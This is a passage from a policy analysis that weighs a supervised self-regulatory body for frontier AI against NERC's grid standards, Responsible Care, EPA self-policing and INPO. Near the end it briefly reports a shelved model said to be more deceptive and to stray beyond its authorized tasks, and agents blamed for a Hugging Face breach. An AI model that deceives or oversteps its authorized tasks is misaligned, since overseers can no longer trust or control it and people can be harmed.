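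Financial interests are easier to regulate than friendships. Suppose an engineer on loan to the SRO owns $5 million of her employer's shares. A ruling that changes the company's value by 2% changes the value of her shares by $100,000, and she might also gain from a ruling that delays a competitor. Thomas proposes a separate enforcement staff. Its members should also have to sell any shares in developers and their main suppliers, and wait a year or so before joining a company they have examined. The high salaries Thomas proposes would make these conditions easier to accept.

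### Whether an agency would do better

Thomas answers the critics by saying that every regulatory scheme can be captured, and that an SRO with a supervisor has more ways to prevent it. The first claim is true, since companies can lobby an agency, supply most of its information and hire its staff. FERC has trouble recruiting engineers because utilities pay more, so it also relies on the industry for information.

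An agency is also more exposed to politics. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned after about three months, apparently while CAISI was losing influence to other parts of the government. Keeping a company's former employees out of a regulator can be a reasonable precaution or a way to punish the company, and outsiders may have trouble telling which.

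The second part of Thomas's answer depends on whether the two bodies check each other. Developers that want a weak rule would have to persuade the SRO to write it and the supervisor to approve it. That is harder than persuading one agency, unless the supervisor relies on the SRO for its facts. FERC could question NERC's enforcement partly because its own staff had seen the files. An AI supervisor would need to go further and test some of the models itself, choosing them without the SRO's advice. If it found dangers that the SRO's tests had missed, it would have grounds to order a better rule.

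## Effects on reliability and compliance culture

The standards have been binding on utilities for more than 19 years, long enough to assess their effects. The most direct test is whether the grid fails less often or less severely. Inspectors see only a small part of what a company does, so it also matters whether utilities have developed a compliance culture, meaning the habits, incentives and internal checks that make a company follow rules even when inspectors aren't checking.

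### Reliability since 2007

NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* (2025) calls the transmission system "demonstrably more reliable and resilient", with shorter and less severe outages and faster repairs. The supporting figures mostly cover recent years. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) combines each day's losses of generation, transmission and customer demand into a severity index, on which higher numbers are worse.

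| Year | Severity index, total for the year | Hours in which operators deliberately cut off customers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 477.9 | 22.4 |
| 2021 | 536.6 | 70.5 |
| 2022 | 519.3 | 56.5 |
| 2023 | 471.7 | 0 |
| 2024 | 493.0 | 0.4 |

The index has no clear trend. The 2024 total was about 2% below the average of the previous four years but 5% above 2023. Hours of deliberate power cuts fell much further, but they depend heavily on the weather. All the hours in 2021 came from the February cold spell that hit Texas, and 35.5 of the hours in 2022 came from Winter Storm Elliott.

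Comparing one bad storm with another is more informative. In January 2024, arctic weather brought record cold and high demand to much of the United States, but operators did not have to cut off anyone's power. NERC judged the effect on the grid much less severe than in similar earlier storms, and said the changes recommended after the 2021 and 2022 storms had proved effective. The first binding cold-weather standards had taken effect nine months earlier, so they may have helped. But Texas had also adopted its own winter rules for power plants, and owners had seen how much money a frozen plant can lose.

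The latest edition, from June 2026, has mixed results. Conventional power plants again did better in the hardest winter week of 2025, which NERC attributes partly to weatherization, according to the American Public Power Association. But over the full year their forced outage rate, which measures capacity lost to unplanned breakdowns, rose to 9.2%, compared with a normal 7–8%. Utility Dive (2026) quotes NERC's explanation that most large coal units are more than 40 years old, and that neither they nor the large gas plants were built to start and stop as often as they now do. Plants improved in the conditions the new standards address but got worse over the full year, which is consistent with the standards working only for the dangers they cover.

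Regional figures are mixed too. In Texas, automatic outages on the largest lines fell from 2.06 per 100 miles in 2024 to 1.83 in 2025, while the share of protective device operations that were faulty rose from 4.6% to 6.0% (Texas RE, 2026). In the West, a significant outage in late 2025 turned several indicators red in WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026).

Independent researchers have studied longer periods, though mostly before the standards could have had much effect. *Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) found no decline in the frequency of large blackouts from 1984 to 2006, so the voluntary system was not on course to solve the problem. *An Examination of Temporal Trends in Electricity Reliability Based on Reports from U.S. Electric Utilities* (Eto and colleagues, 2012) used 2000–2009 data from 155 utilities that made about half of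 American electricity sales. It found that the average frequency and duration of customers' power interruptions both rose by about 2% a year. Most interruptions start on local lines that NERC doesn't regulate, however, so this result is weak evidence about its standards. Neither study was designed to isolate the effect of making the standards binding.

### Trees touching lines

Tree contacts offer a narrower test, because NERC has counted them since 2004 and one standard covers only them. A "grow-in" happens when a company lets a tree grow into its line, which violates the standard. A "fall-in" happens when a tree falls onto a line, often in a storm and from land the company doesn't control. Fall-ins from outside the company's corridor don't violate the standard.

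The charts in NERC's *Vegetation-Related Transmission Outage Report* (2009) give the number of grow-ins on lines of 230 kV and above.

| Year | Grow-ins | Status of the tree standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 7 | Voluntary rules |
| 2005 | 15 | Voluntary rules |
| 2006 | 9 | Voluntary rules |
| 2007 | 15 | Binding from June |
| 2008 | 11 | Binding |
| 2009, to September | 3 | Binding |

Grow-ins fell sharply in 2009, but they had not fallen when the standard first became binding. The drop was probably not luck. If grow-ins had continued at the 2005–2008 average of 12.5 a year, the chance of seeing three or fewer in nine months would have been less than 2%. This calculation assumes that they are independent and spread evenly over the year, though most happen in the summer, which the nine months included. The delay makes sense, since a company needs a season or two to clear its backlog, and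 the first penalties took time to arrive.

Lower electricity demand may also have contributed. A line heats up and sags closer to the trees below as it carries more power. American electricity use fell by about 4% in 2009, during the recession, so some lines probably sagged less. The standard seems to have had the larger effect, but the figures can't separate the two.

Later evidence suggests that grow-ins became rare but did not disappear. From January 2020 to August 2025, NERC and the Regional Entities settled eight violations of the duty to keep trees a minimum distance from most lines, according to Reisinger's *Enforcement Explained* (2025). That is about 1.4 a year, but it isn't directly comparable with the earlier counts, because a company can break the distance rule without causing an outage and several newer cases were still open. Fall-ins from outside the corridor, which the standard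 doesn't forbid, averaged about 28 a year.

The standard also covers only part of the problem, because it applies mainly to lines of 200 kV and above. ReliabilityFirst's *Vegetation Management* reports that most tree-related outages in the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic region are on lines between 100 and 199 kV. Across North America, the rates in NERC's 2025 assessment imply about 400 tree-related outage events a year on lines of 100 kV and above. These events had the lowest average severity of the 13 categories of cause that NERC compared. The low severity is encouraging because trees helped start the 2003 blackout, and it is what one would expect if companies had learned to keep trees away from their most important lines.

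### Why the cause is hard to show

Large blackouts are too rare to show whether binding standards have made them less frequent. The grid has had roughly one large cascading blackout since 2007, in the Southwest in 2011. Suppose the voluntary system produced one every ten years on average, and binding standards halved that rate. The chance of exactly one in 19 years would be 28% at the old rate and 37% at the new one, so that outcome would be almost as likely if the standards had no effect.

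Smaller failures are common enough to count, but changes in the grid complicate comparisons between years. Batteries and solar plants have replaced many coal plants, and groups of data centers now disconnect at once, removing more demand than most power stations supply. In February 2025, one transmission fault in the East led data centers to drop 1.8 gigawatts of demand. If reliability holds steady under these conditions, the standards may be preventing an increase in failures, and an average over the years would not show that effect.

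Better monitoring can also make a company's safety record look worse. In late 2018, one company in the eastern grid found that its operators couldn't always tell when they had exceeded an important safety limit. It improved its software, and the number of violations it reported rose steeply. In 2019, the eastern grid recorded 38 violations lasting more than ten minutes, an all-time high. The company then worked to reduce them, and by 2024 the eastern grid had only one. A researcher could therefore have concluded that the grid was deteriorating or improving dramatically, depending on whether they started counting in 2017 or 2019.

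Finally, no comparable group of utilities was exempt from the rules. Congress made the standards binding at once in every state except Alaska and Hawaii, whose grids are small and isolated. The lower-voltage lines that the tree standard leaves out could serve as a rough comparison group, but NERC's national database of transmission outages began only in 2008, after the standard was already binding. An AI regulator could avoid these problems with little effort by collecting incident reports for a year before imposing penalties, or by introducing some rules for different developers at different times, though with a dozen developers the results would still be rough.

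### What FERC and NERC reward

In its *Policy Statement on Compliance* (2008), FERC said it looks for senior managers who take an active part in compliance, measures to prevent violations, prompt detection and reporting, and remediation. It tied fines to these factors in its *Revised Policy Statement on Penalty Guidelines* (2010), which covers FERC's own investigations. A company that had an effective compliance program, reported itself, cooperated and accepted responsibility could pay at least 90% less than a company that did none of this. The fine goes up if senior managers took part in the violation or ignored it.

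NERC gives similar credit without a fixed formula. Lighter auditing for companies with good controls may be worth more to a utility than a discount on a fine it doesn't expect to pay.

In the early years, even trivial violations needed a full case file, so a utility's safest course was to produce documents. It could hire a compliance department to assemble evidence for auditors without changing much about how its engineers worked. An engineer who noticed a small lapse had reason to hesitate to record it, because doing so might lead to months of paperwork without making the grid any more reliable.

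The tree standard shows how NERC moved toward standards based on results. The first version relied on an outside reference for the distances between trees and lines. In *Revisions to Reliability Standard for Transmission Vegetation Management* (2013), FERC approved a version that put minimum distances in the standard itself. It also required owners to inspect every covered line each year and finish all of their annual tree work. An inspector can measure the distance from a branch to a wire regardless of how well the owner has documented its plan.

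Risk-based enforcement reduced the paperwork for minor lapses, and NERC's *ERO CMEP Implementation Plan* now describes a mature program as one that focuses on how companies and regulators find and reduce risks. But descriptions of internal controls could become the new paperwork. NERC (2025) proposed in a filing to track whether the Regional Entities review internal controls when they monitor companies. That would measure how often regulators review controls, which is easier than determining whether they work.

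### Whether utilities changed their conduct

NERC's first cybersecurity standards let each company decide which of its facilities were "critical", and most duties applied only to those. In April 2009 Michael Assante, NERC's chief security officer, wrote to the industry that only 31% of separate companies, and 29% of power plant owners and operators, had reported in a survey that they had identified even one critical facility. Some small companies really had none, but Assante was concerned enough to ask every company to look again and assume a facility was critical unless the company could show otherwise. NERC later replaced the companies' discretion with fixed criteria.

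This looks like compliance without a compliance culture, because a company could follow the written procedure and still exempt itself from the rules. An AI developer that decides for itself which models are dangerous enough to need testing would have the same temptation to exempt itself, with more money at stake.

There are also signs of improvement. *Beyond Regulatory Capture* (Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg, 2018) argues that regulators and utilities built up their expertise together through the process of developing the grid's cybersecurity rules. The eastern company that found its own monitoring fault in 2018 accepted a temporarily worse record to fix the problem, as a regulator would wish. FERC's recent security audits found that most companies' procedures met the standards. Fewer than one in six of the more serious violations repeat an earlier one with a similar cause. This evidence suggests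 competent compliance, but none of it compares utilities' conduct now with their conduct before 2007.

By 2025, utilities had had 18 years to learn the rule on keeping trees away from power lines, and nobody disputes its purpose. Reisinger, a lawyer at ReliabilityFirst, still found basic faults. Some companies left too much time between inspections or inspected lines when the trees had no leaves. Others never added new lines to the clearing schedule. Several handed nearly all the work to contractors and did not check it properly. Since 2020, about 58% of settled tree violations have posed a serious risk, the highest share for any standard outside cybersecurity and physical security. Their average penalty, more than $200,000, is also the highest in that group.

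An AI developer may also rely on contractors for training data, evaluations and security. A sound policy at headquarters has little effect if nobody checks the contractors' work.

Equipment standards and fines have not eliminated ordinary mistakes. The only reliability indicator that NERC rated "actionable" (the category for a problem that calls for a response) in its 2025 assessment was transformer outages caused by human error.

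Researchers could interview maintenance crews and control-room staff at a random sample of utilities, asking whether they would report their own mistakes, what happened the last time someone did, and whether managers ever discourage reporting. If they repeated the interviews every few years and published the results by type of company, regulators could see whether the incentives were influencing the people who do the work.

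### Three other industries

The grid has no comparison group, so research on other industries gives better evidence about when self-regulation changes companies' behavior. Three cases differ mainly in how companies' promises were enforced.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is the closest of them to a voluntary AI accord. The industry's main American trade association adopted it in 1989, after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning, but in its first decade the program had no outside certification or real penalties.

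*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with nonmembers, using government data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. After adjusting for plant size and line of business, the paper found that companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and that members then reduced their emissions more slowly than nonmembers. It concluded that a program without explicit sanctions attracts companies that want the reputation without the effort.

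Members may have differed from nonmembers in ways the researchers couldn't measure. But *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used a method designed to deal with that problem and reached a similar result. It estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar nonmembers.

*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, found the opposite for accidents and estimated that membership reduced them by more than two-thirds. A likely reason is that an explosion seriously harms the company, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. If AI is similar, a voluntary body could do quite well at preventing failures that would embarrass a developer but badly at preventing harm that nobody would trace to the developer.

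The second case concerns companies that promised to police themselves while a government agency could still inspect and fine them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that find violations through their own audits, report them promptly and fix them. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to learn which of those that had committed to self-policing improved their practices and compliance.

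Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment to police themselves if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or already had a poor compliance record. The study concluded that self-policing can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

A companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), supports NERC's leniency toward companies that report themselves. It found that facilities that voluntarily disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that regulators were justified in shifting inspections away from them. But the EPA still had its own inspectors, so a company could not assume that an unreported violation would stay hidden.

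The third case is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experts from other companies. The team watches people work, grades the plant and reports to its senior managers. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, which puts pressure on those with the worst results.

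INPO has strong backing from the industry's insurer and its regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires operators to carry more than $1 billion in property insurance for each site, and the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The NRC can also close a plant. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked much better once the NRC had acted. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how INPO criticized the plant's management for years without getting the problems fixed. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then condemned the company's leadership, and top executives left.

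The nuclear industry's record improved a great deal. INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical reactor had shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s and now usually went a year without an automatic shutdown. INPO was only partly responsible, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and the operators gained experience. INPO's peer reviewers also missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had missed it too. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, also failed to trim the trees that helped start the blackout a year later.

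| | Responsible Care, first decade | Self-policing under the EPA | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked? | Mostly the companies themselves | The companies and government inspectors | Teams from INPO and other operators, and government inspectors |
| What could happen to a company that broke its promise? | Almost nothing | Ordinary fines | Higher premiums, pressure from other chief executives, and closure by the NRC |
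| How strong is the evidence? | Several statistical studies with comparison groups | Two statistical studies with comparison groups | Trends and case histories, without a comparison group |
| What happened? | Pollution fell more slowly than at nonmembers; accidents fell | Many companies improved, especially under close inspection | Performance improved greatly, with some serious lapses |

These cases support a supervised SRO over a voluntary one and suggest that a supervisor should keep inspecting even when members seem to behave well. They also make the Joint Commitment look fragile, because developers signed it under political pressure after the Hugging Face breach and it has neither regular inspections nor penalties. Short and Toffel's results suggest that follow-through will be weak, especially among companies that neglected their earlier pledges.

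### Signs of culture at AI developers

In the best recent sign of restraint, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

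The decision is stronger evidence of a safety culture than a published policy, because OpenAI gave up a product it had expected to sell. It also means somebody ran the tests, reported a bad result and persuaded management to act on it. A company with no safety culture would have failed at one of these steps.

But the circumstances made restraint easier. The news came out on September 28, the day before the White House signing, and OpenAI's agents had recently caused the Hugging Face breach, so a second failure would have been very damaging. A model that strays beyond its instructions is also a poor product, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hold it back. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most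 alignment tests.

A harder test would be a model that customers love, with a danger they would never notice, when a competitor is ahead. Outsiders would also learn more if developers disclosed every release they delayed for safety reasons, the standard each model missed, and what they changed before releasing a successor. At present, outsiders hear only about the cases that a company or a reporter chooses to reveal, which is like judging grid utilities by the repairs they announce.

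Staff departures are evidence to the contrary. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". People who give up highly paid jobs to make such complaints are probably sincere. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* cites continuing resignations over underinvestment in safety as a reason to create an SRO.

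Resignations are hard to use as a measure of safety culture. A company that hires many people who care about safety will lose more people in protest than one that hires none, so the second company could look better even though its culture is worse. The people who leave also see only part of what happens. It would be more useful to know how many staff raised a formal concern, how many of those concerns changed a decision, and whether the people who raised them still worked there a year later.

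Companies can also discourage departing staff from speaking, so employees' silence isn't evidence of a good culture. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had used exit documents to threaten departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

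California's SB 53 now bars developers from retaliating against some of these employees for reporting, on reasonable grounds, a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who sees colleagues skip a test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking and so may not cover a danger that breaks no law.

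Nuclear workers have broader protection. Since 1978 federal law has forbidden employers, including contractors, to punish workers who raise nuclear safety concerns. An AI statute could do the same for everyone who works on a covered model, including outside evaluators. Its value would depend on a regulator that investigates complaints quickly, because a fired engineer's lawsuit may not be decided until years after the model is released.

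### Licensed safety officers

Thomas's proposal for licensed safety officers is meant to strengthen the people inside each company whose job is to object. The officers of all the companies would form a standing committee that could report new risks directly to the SRO's board. He models the committee on NERC's Reliability and Security Technical Committee, a group of industry experts. He also hopes the SRO would become a professional home for the officers, as professional bodies are for actuaries and lawyers.

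The license could help an officer in an argument with a manager. "I would lose my license" is easier to say than "I disagree with you", and harder to overrule. Since other developers would recognize the license, an officer who refused to sign would also have a better chance of finding another job. But with only a dozen employers, that chance might be small if word spread that the officer was difficult. The committee could reduce this risk by connecting officers with peers at other companies who understand why they refused.

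NERC's experience with individual credentials is narrower. It certifies the control-room operators who run the transmission grid, and they must pass an examination and keep up their training. This works because the industry broadly agrees on what an operator needs to know. An examination for AI safety officers could cover test procedures, incident reporting and the SRO's rules, but it could hardly certify good judgment about a new model's dangers, because experts still disagree about how to assess them.

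A license doesn't guarantee good conduct either. The operators who slept on shift at Peach Bottom held individual licenses from the NRC, which later fined some of them personally. Their licenses imposed a duty on them, but their managers had tolerated the sleeping.

A company could also keep asking officers until one signs. Suppose it has five licensed officers, each with a 20% chance of approving a doubtful model. If they decide independently and the company may ask each in turn, it has a 67% chance of getting a signature. The rules should therefore require the company to report every refusal to the SRO, with the officer's reasons, before anyone else may approve the same model. The SRO would then learn about a dispute while it could still order more tests.

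The officers would also need some job protection. The SRO should forbid bonuses that depend on releasing a model on schedule, because they would undermine the license. A company should have to notify the SRO before it dismisses or reassigns an officer, and the officer should be able to speak to the SRO's staff privately. If the head of a release team can remove an officer who refuses to sign and get a replacement's signature the next day, the license will mostly be useful for identifying whom to blame in an investigation.
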